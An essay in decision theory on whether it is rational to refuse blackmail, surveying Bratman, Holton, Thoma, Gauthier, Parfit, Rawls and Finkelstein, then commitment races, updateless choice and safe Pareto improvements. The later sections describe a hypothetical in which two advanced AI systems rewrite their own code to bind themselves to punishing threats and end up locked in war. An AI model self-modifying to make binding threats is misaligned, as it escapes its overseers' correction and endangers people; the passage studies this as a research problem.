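Habit may be more reliable than a second decision. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises cases in which people leave a plan alone without deciding to, because they have acquired useful habits about when to reconsider. A police officer trained to refuse every bribe may never weigh the offer. But a blackmailer, unlike a tempting dessert, has an interest in breaking such a habit, and can write again, send photographs, set a deadline, and explain exactly how much the target would save by paying.

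Holton agrees that someone offered the toxin deal only once could not intend to drink the toxin. But according to Hinchman, he thinks this would change if such deals were common. Holton imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to endure suffering that will be pointless by the time it comes. Parents would then have good reason to raise their children not to reconsider such intentions. Those children could expect to follow through, and so could form the intentions. By the same reasoning, people surrounded by blackmailers would do well to raise children who never reconsider a refusal.

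Hinchman replies that repetition does not solve the problem. Each morning the money is already in the bank, and anyone who thinks about it can see that he could keep the money and avoid the illness by not drinking. If he drinks, he will regret it, however useful his disposition has been. Holton's best answer would be that reconsidering is harmful, because someone who breaks one resolution will find it harder to believe in his next. But someone who drinks for this reason is drinking to preserve his confidence in himself, and no longer needs a rule against reconsidering.

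### Firmness, obstinacy and foreseen threats

Holton and Bratman both accept that people should sometimes reconsider their plans. Holton describes someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. After one day, his thirst is far worse than he expected. If he persists, he is merely being stubborn, because he resolved for a trivial reason and misjudged the desire he would have to resist. A target of blackmail usually has a better reason for its resolution. If it resolved to refuse knowing that it would suffer a harm of 100, and the blackmailer now threatens that harm, its fear is what the resolution was supposed to defeat. If he threatens a harm of 10,000 that the target had never considered, the target resembles the thirsty man, because it misjudged the fear it would have to resist.

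Bratman restricts his defence of habits for a similar reason. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused some moral theorists of "rule-worship", following a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would be better. A habit of not reconsidering can justify a target in refusing without further thought, but it gives less support to a target that has already reconsidered and found it would do better to pay.

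Holton also argues that giving up a resolution is not weak-willed if one has become convinced that it rested on a false premise, provided that the conviction is not a rationalisation prompted by the temptation. This suggests that whether a threat the target foresaw counts as new information depends on whether it is evidence against the premise of the target's resolution. That premise was that a known refuser rarely receives threats, and if the target knew the exact odds, a single threat is not evidence against it.

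Real targets seldom know the odds so exactly. Suppose the target is 90 per cent sure that blackmailers take account of its reputation, in which case it has a 0.02 chance of a threat each year. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they ignore reputation, in which case it has a 0.5 chance. If a letter comes in the first year, the probability that they ignore its reputation becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / [(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.02)] = 0.74.

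The target now has good reason to think that its policy does not work. If it keeps refusing, it can expect to lose about 37 a year, compared with 5 if it yields. But if the letter comes after ten years without a threat, the probability that blackmailers ignore its reputation is only about 0.3 per cent, because such a long gap would have been very unlikely if they did. The target should reconsider only in the first case, even though it knew in both that a threat might come.

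A frightened target might do this calculation badly, since it would like to believe that its policy has failed. It could decide in advance what would count as a reason to reconsider, such as a threat within the first few years or proof that the blackmailer had never heard of the target's reputation. It could then check for those reasons instead of thinking through the whole decision under pressure.

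*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers an alternative for someone whose judgement has already changed, which is to treat the change as a disagreement with his past self. A target who now thinks that one payment would do no harm might remember thinking otherwise last month, when he was calm and knew as much about blackmailers as he does today. He may then have reason to doubt his present opinion, just as he would if an equally well-informed friend disagreed. This would help the target with fifty years to come if fear had distorted his view of the later costs. It would not help a target who faces his last threat and can pay in secret. His earlier self also knew that once such a letter arrived, paying would cost 10 and refusing 100, so the two do not disagree.

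### Which preferences set the standard

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) asks whether an agent could do better by its own standards if it resisted temptation. Her example is a woman who likes to watch a television programme during her coffee break. At first she prefers one episode to none, and none to two, because she will not finish her work if she watches two. After the first episode, she prefers to watch another, but later she wishes she had stopped. If she foresees this and always acts on her current preference, she will watch nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

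Gauthier's test seems to help her. After the first episode, she compares stopping now with never having made a resolution, in which case she would have watched nothing. She prefers stopping now, so she should keep her resolution. Thoma objects that stopping after one episode is the best strategy only by the viewer's initial preferences, because once she is tempted, she prefers a strategy that lets her watch two. If an agent's preferences set the standard of rationality, the standard changes when they do, and it applies to strategies as well as single acts.

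In later work, Gauthier suggested that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future. Even as the woman is about to start the second episode, she wants to stop after one tomorrow. Gauthier thought she should therefore adopt a strategy of resisting every time. But Thoma points out that the woman would prefer a strategy of resisting every time except today. The woman could respond that people who make such exceptions generally do worse in life, but she would then want to make just one exception to the rule against exceptions.

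Thoma also rejects McClennen's suggestion that the woman's earlier and later selves can cooperate. If they are like separate people, the later self never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without being asked. He may feel grateful, but returning the favour would not serve his own ends. If the selves are the same person, the woman has changed her mind, and she has no more reason to satisfy her old preference than the farmer has to help a neighbour who no longer wants help.

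Another possibility is that people's preferences sometimes misrepresent what they really care about. If the woman cares more about her work throughout, and the programme has only briefly confused her, she should stop watching because that serves her real concerns, and she needs no special argument for resolve. If her real concerns have changed, the earlier objections apply again. Thoma allows one special case, in which a person's concerns permit either preference. Sticking to one preference could then save her from an outcome that is worse according to both, such as watching nothing.

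The preference someone has under pressure may also be the more accurate one. Thoma mentions Andreou's example of a woman who carefully resolves to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Similarly, a blackmail victim may discover when she sees the threat that she cares much more about her privacy than she had thought, and in that case she would not be weak-willed if she paid.

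Unlike these people, a target whose preferences stay the same prefers losing 10 to losing 100 before the letter comes, when it reads the letter, and when it looks back, so it has no earlier, wiser preference for resolve to protect. But Thoma's objection to Gauthier does not apply to it either, because it can judge every policy by a single standard.

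## Whether a policy's success justifies each act under it

In the worked example, an agent that always refuses blackmail expects to lose 2 a year, and one that always pays expects to lose 5. Gauthier and McClennen treated results like this as evidence about rationality itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count it in favour of functional decision theory that its followers end up better off. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

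1. Agents who follow through on useful commitments do better over their lives than agents who always choose whatever will have the best results from then on.
2. The correct theory of rationality is the one whose followers do best.
3. Following through is therefore rational, even on occasions when it leaves the agent worse off.

### Who does better

The first premise depends on which agents one compares. Refusers do better than payers overall, but worse among people who have already received a letter. Both comparisons are correct, so the figures cannot show which one measures a theory's success.

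A theory should also be judged by the success its followers can expect, not simply by how things turn out. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone choosing between a certain $1 and a one in ten chance of $100. Taking the chance is reasonable if she cares only about money and does not mind risk, although she will probably get nothing. But the refuser's expectations change when the letter arrives, and the two sides disagree about which expectations count.

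Parfit doubted that followers of the standard self-interest theory would do worse than followers of Gauthier's. The standard theory holds that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. Acquiring a useful disposition is itself an act, so becoming a refuser is rational on this theory, as it is on Gauthier's. The theories differ only on whether her later refusal is rational. Followers of the standard theory do worse only if they cannot acquire a disposition to do what they think irrational.

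Gauthier had claimed this about the intention to retaliate. Parfit accepted that people might sometimes need drugs or hypnosis to acquire such a disposition, and that these methods have disadvantages. Someone who believed that retaliating was rational might acquire the disposition more easily. But she would have to acquire that belief while knowing that retaliation would be pointless and suicidal, and the belief's usefulness would not make it easy to accept.

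A defender of the standard theory could also deny that its followers miss out on rewards for intentions. Suppose the billionaire in the toxin puzzle will pay the million to anyone who intends at midnight to give back $1 of it the next day. Surely a rational person could form this intention. If she can, the theory isn't self-defeating, provided it assesses intentions by their results over the whole problem and not only by what is still to come.

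Accepting that proviso means conceding much of what was in dispute, and it does not clearly help a blackmail target. Once she has received the letter, paying still leaves her better off than refusing, even when she counts everything that has actually happened to her. Refusing is better only if she also counts the possible outcomes in which no letter came.

Some agents have no best result against which to measure success. Verbeek describes someone who knows nothing about the chances of three events and chooses the bet with the smallest maximum regret. Her regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got from the available bets.

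| Bet | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

With all three bets available, her maximum regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she prefers A. Suppose she must either take B now or give it up and choose between A and C later. Once B is gone, her maximum regret is still $8 for A but only $6 for C, so she will prefer C. A resolute chooser would stick to her plan and take A, while a sophisticated chooser would foresee that she would later choose C, and so take B now.

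The resolute chooser seems to have done better, but success cannot show which way of choosing is right. When she compares the bets in pairs, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so none of them is best by her own standard. This problem does not arise for the blackmail target, whose preferences stay the same.

### Whether success is the right test

Gauthier at first used the standard theory to argue for his own. People would do better if they believed his theory, so the standard theory implied that they should believe it. Parfit reports a dilemma that the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested in reply. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it does not matter what it implies people should believe. Either way, this implication is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

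Gauthier later argued directly for his theory, but he still seemed to rely on the claim that people would benefit from accepting it. Parfit objected that a belief about rationality can be useful without being true. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the beliefs would remain false. Parfit supposed that the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, two people might benefit from contradictory beliefs, which could not both be true.

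Gauthier also objected that, on the standard theory, being rational could make people worse off. Parfit replied that people can also benefit from reasoning badly about matters of fact, and that this does not make their reasoning good. A theory of rationality should allow that irrationality sometimes benefits people.

A defender could answer that the demon rewards people for their beliefs, however they act, while a blackmailer leaves refusers alone because of how they would act. The defender could then compare theories only by the rewards that depend on how an agent would act. This would exclude the demon's rewards, but it would not answer Parfit's objection that acting on a useful disposition may be only an unwelcome side effect of having it. Blackmailers avoid the refuser because they detect her disposition, so if one threatens her anyway, refusing adds nothing to the protection she has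 already had. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that the disposition and the act can be separated this way, because they think her choice now determines what the blackmailer predicted.

Verbeek distinguishes two claims that the success argument conflates: that a way of choosing must succeed to be right, and that success is enough to make it right. Gauthier and McClennen used the first claim to criticise standard theories and the second to support their own, so someone could accept their criticisms without accepting the theories they proposed instead.

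The philosopher David Velleman objects to both claims. Choosing a theory of choice by its success is itself a choice, so people need some theory for making it, and using the one they are trying to justify would beg the question. Verbeek thinks this is too quick, because a pragmatist can say that accepting a theory of choice does not mean believing it is true. For the pragmatist, the success that comes from accepting it is reason enough. In the toxin puzzle, the pragmatist would count the million as a point in favour of resolute choice even though the billionaire pays for the intention to drink and not for the drinking.

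Gauthier had a further reason for treating action differently from belief. A person may see that her life would go better if she believed something against the evidence. Verbeek's example is a citizen of Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed. But according to Gauthier, a person who recognises as she acts that the act will make her life go better cannot also think it irrational. Buying a lottery ticket at poor odds can be irrational even if the ticket wins, but it would be rational if the buyer knew the ticket would win.

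Verbeek replies that Gauthier compares the wrong things. Belief aims at truth, so the question is whether someone could see that ignoring the evidence would give her more true beliefs. She could not, because seeing this would itself give her evidence. Just as a good way of forming beliefs can still lead to a false one, a good way of choosing can still lead to a bad result. Verbeek concludes that actual success is neither necessary nor sufficient, but that a justified belief in success is necessary. Nobody should do something, or think it rational, once she realises it leads to failure.

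This seems to count against the refuser, who knows that refusing will leave her 90 worse off than paying. But she may have good reason to believe that refusing is the more successful policy. The condition rules out her refusal if it applies to the act and permits her refusal if it applies to the policy, so it does not settle whether she should judge the act or the policy.

### Practices and the acts within them

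Utilitarians, who judge conduct or institutions by their effects on everyone's welfare, have long faced a similar question. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. He defined a practice as an activity whose rules define its roles, moves and penalties, such as a game or a trial. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father can answer that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If he asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father can answer that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer gives a judge's reason, which is the past offence, and the second gives a legislator's, which is what the law will achieve.

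Rawls used this distinction to answer the philosopher E. F. Carritt, who had argued that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if doing so would stop a wave of cruel crimes and everyone thought him guilty. Rawls asked who would have the authority to decide this. He imagined an institution called "telishment", under which senior officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it best for society. It would be hard to stop them from abusing this power, and people would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be framed next. A utilitarian could therefore reject the institution, even if a single hanging might do some good on its own.

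The refuser can similarly argue that, although a single payment may look best, a policy of paying whenever it looks best would attract more blackmailers. Rawls went further and held that the rules of a practice come before the acts they govern. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a baseball player who asks for a fourth strike. He can argue that the rules should be different, but cannot sensibly ask whether the three-strike rule should apply to him this time.

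Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an action under it fits a government's ban on ransoms better than one person's policy of refusing blackmail. People can pay blackmailers or refuse them whether or not anyone has a policy, and someone who asks whether to follow her policy this time has not misunderstood it. She also makes and applies the rule herself, so no one else's authority prevents her from changing it once the blackmail letter has arrived. If the law forbids officials to pay ransoms, however, an official may have no right to ask whether a particular payment would be worthwhile. The legislature can still ask whether to change the law.

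### Rule worship

An agent who makes her own rule is open to Smart's charge of "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman gives the example of a promise made to a dying person on a desert island, where breaking the promise would now do more good. If someone accepts the rule of keeping promises only because of its consequences, it is hard to see how she can ignore the consequences of keeping this one. The problem arises because the same person wants to justify both the rule and the act.

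In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman recognises that his own two-tier theory could face this objection. The theory assesses habits of reconsidering plans by their long-term results, and particular acts by whether they come from plans that the person, following good habits, did not reconsider. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. She might prefer the concert if she reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and may upset other arrangements. If reasonable habits lead her to go in without reconsidering, then on Bratman's view she acts reasonably.

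He restricts this defence, however. If it is obvious to her that she would gain more by changing her plan than she would lose by reconsidering it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, her habits no longer justify sticking to the plan and she must reconsider. Suppose a blackmail target loses 5 by reconsidering. If changing its plan would save only 3, it may reasonably keep the plan. If it can plainly see that paying would save 90, it must reconsider, even if its habit of refusing is useful.

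The habit would still justify refusing under an unrestricted two-tier theory. Bratman attributes this theory to McClennen, who argued that Bratman's own reasons should lead him to accept it. Bratman defended stable plans partly because they help people coordinate, and McClennen thought the toxin puzzle required a person to coordinate with her own future self. Bratman replied that by the afternoon she would clearly see that she had nothing to gain by drinking.

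He thought the unrestricted theory might be suitable for designing an artificial planner. The designer could build in whichever habits of reconsideration worked best in the long run. Unlike a person reflecting on her own policy, the designer would not then have to decide whether to follow those habits in a particular case. McClennen denied having argued for the unrestricted theory and saw no need for different standards for people and machines.

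### Force after a failed threat

In the blackmail examples, following through mainly hurts the agent. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) considers legal practices in which following through hurts someone else. In what Finkelstein calls a preemptive practice, it is permissible to threaten a wrongdoer with harm that nobody could justify inflicting simply to prevent the wrong. Yet if the threat fails, carrying it out sometimes seems permissible.

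Her main example is a police officer who orders a fleeing suspect to stop and then shoots him when he keeps running. Killing a person presumed innocent just to stop him from escaping would be excessive. But the common law allowed deadly force against any suspected felon who ignored a warning. The US Supreme Court later limited this to cases where the officer has probable cause to believe the suspect endangers others.

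Finkelstein argues that in a society that respects individual rights, the police must be able to justify using force against the particular suspect, even if the rule permitting it succeeds overall. She rejects the argument that the shooting is justified because police catch more suspects when they are allowed to carry out such threats, since this uses one suspect as an example to others.

The philosophers Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn tried to justify carrying out a threat by imagining a machine. They argued that if someone may threaten a wrongdoer with harm, he may set a machine to inflict it automatically, and if so, he may inflict it himself. Alexander accepted that this would allow a town to install a machine gun to fire on trespassers on the courthouse lawn, if it gave them adequate warning. Finkelstein objects that with the machine, nobody has to make a decision after the threat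 has failed. The officer does, and the argument provides no account of what could justify his decision.

Her own proposal relies on what she later called the Chance Benefit Thesis. She compares the value of the improved chance of deterrence with the full loss from carrying out the threat. In his 1984 test, Gauthier had instead multiplied that loss by the chance of incurring it.

Suppose Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job, and threatens to tell his wife about his affair if he applies. Deterring him is worth $1,000 to her, but telling his wife would cost her $300. The threat lowers the chance that he will apply from 0.8 to 0.6, so its expected benefit is 0.2 × 1,000, or $200. Before she makes the threat, its expected cost is 0.6 × 300, or $180. If Burt applies anyway, carrying out the threat costs her the full $300.

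The same test applies to the defender in Gauthier's example, whose intention to retaliate lowers the chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.1. An unanswered attack leaves the defender 60 units worse off than peace, and retaliating leaves the defender another 40 units worse off.

| | Benefit of better odds | Cost before the threat is made | Cost after it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail's threat | 200 | 180 | 300 |
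| Deterrent intention | 24 | 4 | 40 |

Both threats pass Gauthier's test and fail Finkelstein's. Her test permits an agent to carry out a failed threat only if making it had improved the odds enough. By analogy, it might justify an officer in shooting a very dangerous suspect if the warning had been likely to stop him. It would not justify firing on trespassers, because keeping people off a lawn does little good. She concedes, though, that moral gains and losses cannot be calculated so exactly.

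Finkelstein finds some support in American law for the claim that a chance is itself a benefit. Courts have compensated patients whose doctors negligently deprived them of a chance of recovery. They calculate the award by multiplying the total damage by the percentage of the chance lost, so a patient who suffered damage of $100,000 after losing a 30 per cent chance would receive $30,000. But a patient who recovered anyway and suffered no damage would receive nothing, so the award depends on the outcome as well as the lost chance.

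Finkelstein also changes the toxin puzzle so that a sincere intention earns only a one in a hundred chance of the million, and the toxin causes only a headache. A man forms the intention, loses the draw, and must then decide whether to drink. If it was rational to drink in the original puzzle because the plan was best at the start, it seems equally rational here. Finkelstein acknowledges that a critic could instead argue that if it is absurd to drink after losing the draw, perhaps it was never rational to drink after winning the million either.

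Finkelstein ultimately suggests an agreement that benefits everyone in advance may justify preemptive practices. A house painter might promise to pay a large penalty for each day he is late, because otherwise the customer would not hire him. Members of a society might similarly accept a rule that permits violence against fleeing suspects, because it protects them all and lets a suspect avoid violence by stopping. But she doubts that mutual advantage is enough to justify otherwise indefensible violence.

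### From the policy to the act

A policy's merit justifies an act under it only if what made the policy worth adopting still gives the agent a reason to perform the act after the policy has failed on this occasion. She would have such a reason if her present choice determined what the blackmailer predicted. She might also have one if she had benefited from an agreement that requires the act, or had accepted a role in which she is not entitled to reopen the question. The usefulness of having the disposition is not enough by itself. In Schelling's Case, taking the drug protected the man from the robber but did not give him a reason to burn his manuscripts.

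## When the threatener is committed too

The case for refusing blackmail assumes that blackmailers choose targets they expect to give in. But a threatener can also commit to threatening people regardless of how he expects them to respond, and to carrying out the threat whenever they refuse. A reputation for refusing gives no protection against him.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose that if the target yields, the threatener gains 10 and the target loses 10. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses 50 and the target loses 100. In the table, the threatener's payoff comes first.

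| | Target's policy is to yield | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener commits to the threat | 10, −10 | −50, −100 |
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, the threatener is committed and the target yields. The threatener would lose 10 by giving up the threat, and the target would lose another 90 by refusing. In the other, the target's policy is to refuse, and the threatener makes no threat. The threatener would lose 50 by making one, and the target would gain nothing by switching to a policy of yielding.

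Each equilibrium requires one side to be ready to do something it would rather not do. Like a policy of refusal, a policy of carrying out refused threats fails subgame perfection, because the threatener would rather save the 50. If the target knew the threatener was free to back down, it could refuse safely without any commitment of its own. Earlier versions of the game left this out by assuming that blackmailers always carry out refused threats.

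Now suppose the threatener cannot tell refusers from yielders, and a share *x* of his targets refuse. Each threat earns him an average of

10(1 − *x*) − 50*x* = 10 − 60*x*,

which is positive only if *x* is below one sixth. Once more than one target in six refuses, threatening stops paying, and the yielders are safe as well. Below that level the threats continue, and each refuser loses 100 without having protected anybody.

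Suppose a share *z* of threateners ignore the target's policy and the others threaten only targets known to yield. By the condition from the worked example, refusing is the better policy for the target when *z* is below 10/100, or one tenth.

These payoffs don't determine which side should give way. Each side would lose 10 by moving from the equilibrium it prefers to the other one. The payoffs add up to 0 in both, so neither is more wasteful, and only a refused threat causes a net loss. The target's larger loss from a conflict doesn't settle the question either. If the threatener lost 200 instead of 50 when a threat was refused, he would have more to lose than the target, and there would still be two equilibria. Threats would then lose him more than they gained, on average, once more than one target in twenty-one refused, but a committed threatener facing a target who yields would still have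 no reason to stop. Most people would say that the threatener is in the wrong because he started it, but that is a moral judgement about how the situation arose, which the payoffs do not include.

### The race to commit first

If neither side has a better claim, each can gain by committing before the other does. In Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out his steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how such a race can go wrong for consequentialists, by which he meant agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their present options result from somebody's past malice. He called them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their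 reputation matters enough.

"First" here refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that discovers the other's commitment will give way to it, so it would have done better to commit before finding out, even though information usually helps a decision-maker.

The blackmail game becomes a race if each side can either commit early, before learning what the other has done, or wait. Suppose that if both wait, each is equally likely to commit first, so the payoffs are halfway between those of the two equilibria.

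| | Target commits early | Target waits |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener commits early | −50, −100 | 10, −10 |
| Threatener waits | 0, 0 | 5, −5 |

The threatener does better by committing early if he thinks the chance that the target will do the same is less than one in eleven. The target's threshold is one in nineteen. If each puts the other's chance of committing early at 5 per cent, both commit, and they end up with −50 and −100.

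Agents can get into this position without meaning to bully anyone. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two advanced AI systems each alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One thinks a side is bullying if it demands more than the Nash bargaining solution gives it. That solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the two systems meet many years later, they are locked into war.

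The two standards can conflict. Suppose two parties, A and B, are bargaining, and A can get up to 5 while B gets 10. A can get more than 5, up to 10, but each extra unit reduces B's share by two. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, since no other deal has a product above 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7, because the most either could get is 10. If A is committed to getting 6.7 and B to getting 10, they cannot agree, although each is asking only for what it considers fair.

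Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents might make bad commitments, because each has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking, though all would benefit from thinking longer. He also thought threats and costly fights could be more common among AIs than the objection that they are fairly rare among people suggests, because an AI could bind itself by changing its code, while people can seldom make themselves do anything so reliably. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily for her, she could not make the threat binding. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

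### Why updateless choice does not end the race

Yudkowsky and Soares's agent refuses mechanical blackmail because the blackmailer predicts its choice and acts on the prediction. A threatener can reason the same way. If targets pay when they predict that he will carry out a refused threat, his best policy is to carry it out. An updateless agent on either side therefore stands firm if it expects the other side to respond to its firmness, and both sides may expect this.

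Two agents can end up in conflict even if each allows for the possibility that the other will not respond to its policy. Suppose the target initially believes that 5 per cent of threateners ignore their targets' policies. It expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by yielding, so it adopts a policy of refusal. The threatener initially believes that 10 per cent of targets will refuse and the rest will yield to a committed threatener. He expects to gain 4 from each threat, so he commits to threatening everyone. When they meet, each has the policy that looked best before it knew anything about the other, and under updateless choice, both should keep it.

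A defender of refusal could correctly reply that it is irrational to threaten someone who is known to refuse. But the threatener may have committed himself before he knew this about his target, when he reasonably expected to meet somebody else. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". He once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

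In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. If both agents commit before simulating each other, neither can give in to the other, but they also have no way to avoid making incompatible demands.

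### Leaving room for new possibilities

An agent that commits in a hurry may not have thought of everything that matters. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent has thought of each possibility and given it some probability. Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and knows exactly how Alice will respond. If he dares and she swerves, she loses 1. If both dare, they crash and she loses 10. If he swerves, she can dare and lose nothing. These are the target's payoffs from the blackmail game, divided by ten. A normal predictor dares only if he foresees that Alice will swerve, so her best policy is always to dare.

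Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. If she thinks he is crazy with probability *p*, she expects to lose 10*p* by always daring and 1 by swerving when he dares, so she should swerve if *p* is above one tenth. But suppose she adopts the policy of daring without ever having considered that a predictor might be crazy, and the possibility occurs to her only after she sees him dare.

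A closed-minded agent would keep to its old plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If Alice decides that she should have considered the two kinds of predictor equally likely, her old plan has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves. She corrects her starting beliefs but otherwise remains updateless, so she still doesn't count the dare as evidence that this predictor is crazy.

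A normal predictor can exploit this. He knows that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. She loses 1, though he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues argue that no version of updateless choice can always be the best policy by the agent's corrected beliefs and also prevent this kind of exploitation. They would rather be exploited sometimes, because a closed-minded Alice crashes into every crazy predictor she meets. Parfit's castaway in Your Fatal Threat had a similar difficulty, since his companion could exploit any exception to his disposition.

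Open-minded agents can therefore recover from some commitments they made in ignorance, but they can still get into races, because each may gain by being the first to do something the other has not thought of. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose its corrected probabilities and when it would prefer to become closed-minded. Becoming closed-minded might be worthwhile if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

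### Reducing the cost of a clash

Another approach is to limit the damage when commitments clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and can leave some better off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in 2022 for people who send delegates to act for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would do 30 worth of damage to each side, and the stronger side would win with probability 0.6. The expected value of war is then 30 for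 the stronger side and 10 for the weaker, compared with 60 and 40 for the lottery.

An early form of the idea was the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. The target arranges to respond to threats against something worthless exactly as it would to threats against something it values. For example, a collector might commit to treating a threat to burn a cheap copy of her favourite painting like a threat to burn the original. If she refuses and the threatener follows through, she loses only the copy.

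He will threaten the copy instead of the original only if he does at least as well that way. So she must be just as likely to give in, and he should lose slightly less by burning the copy than by burning the original. But if he loses much less, she will attract more threats. With the payoffs above, the threatener loses 50 when a target refuses, so he gains on average by threatening as long as fewer than one target in six refuses. If he lost only 20, he would gain as long as fewer than one in three refused.

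DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that act through computer programs that can read each other's source code. Even these agents can make incompatible demands. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get nothing. Each principal may expect the other's program to insist on its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never compromises. If both expect this, both submit programs that never compromise, and the meeting does not take place.

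The proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate:

1. It works out what would happen if both sides kept to their original demands.
2. If the result is wasteful, it lists alternatives it would accept that make neither side worse off.
3. If the two lists overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they keep to their original demands.

The sides could still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to list enough alternatives to guarantee both sides at least the worst payoff they could get from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each side, which they get from the third slot. A program can limit this compromise to programs that would otherwise leave it with less, so it keeps the chance of a better deal with a more accommodating one. The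 proof assumes that neither side expects the other to punish it for offering the compromise.

In the blackmail game, the guarantee would be 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. They could reach it if the target destroyed 10 of its own money instead of handing it over. Both would do much better than the −50 and −100 they would otherwise get after a refusal. But if threateners can count on this compromise, they no longer risk losing 50. Threatening is then profitable as long as anyone yields, and a refuser whom they would once have left alone loses 10 each time, just as a yielder does. The theorem does not exclude this, because it takes each side's beliefs about the other's program as given and leaves out whether the prospect of a compromise would make both sides bolder.

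In a later research plan, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that such methods can reduce the damage from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. He also warns that agents might undermine each other's incentives to accept them, or make commitments that rule them out. These methods also face practical obstacles. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each side can read the other's program exactly, and suggest that countries could approximate this by passing climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) consider commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find that computing whether a safe improvement exists is sometimes easy, but in other settings belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general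 method.

### Refusing some of the time

A target can also limit the damage on its own. A threatener expects to lose by making a threat once the chance of refusal is above one in six, so a target that refuses slightly more often than that, and yields otherwise, deters any threatener who responds to its policy. Against a threatener who ignores its policy, the target loses about (5/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 100) = 25 on average, instead of the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

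| Share of threateners who ignore the target's policy | Always yield | Always refuse | Refuse about one time in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 12.5 |

The figures are the target's expected losses each time it meets a potential threatener. Always refusing is better than always yielding only if fewer than 10 per cent of threateners ignore the target's policy, but refusing one time in six is better than always yielding as long as that share is below 40 per cent.

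Some defenders of updateless choice recommend the same method for disagreements about fairness. Suppose a woman and a man have to divide 10, and she thinks they should get 5 each. If he demands 6, she accepts with a probability just below five sixths. He can then expect slightly less than 5, so he gains nothing by asking for more than she considers fair. If he honestly thinks 6 is his fair share, they will still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas Kokotajlo's two AI systems would have gone to war every time.

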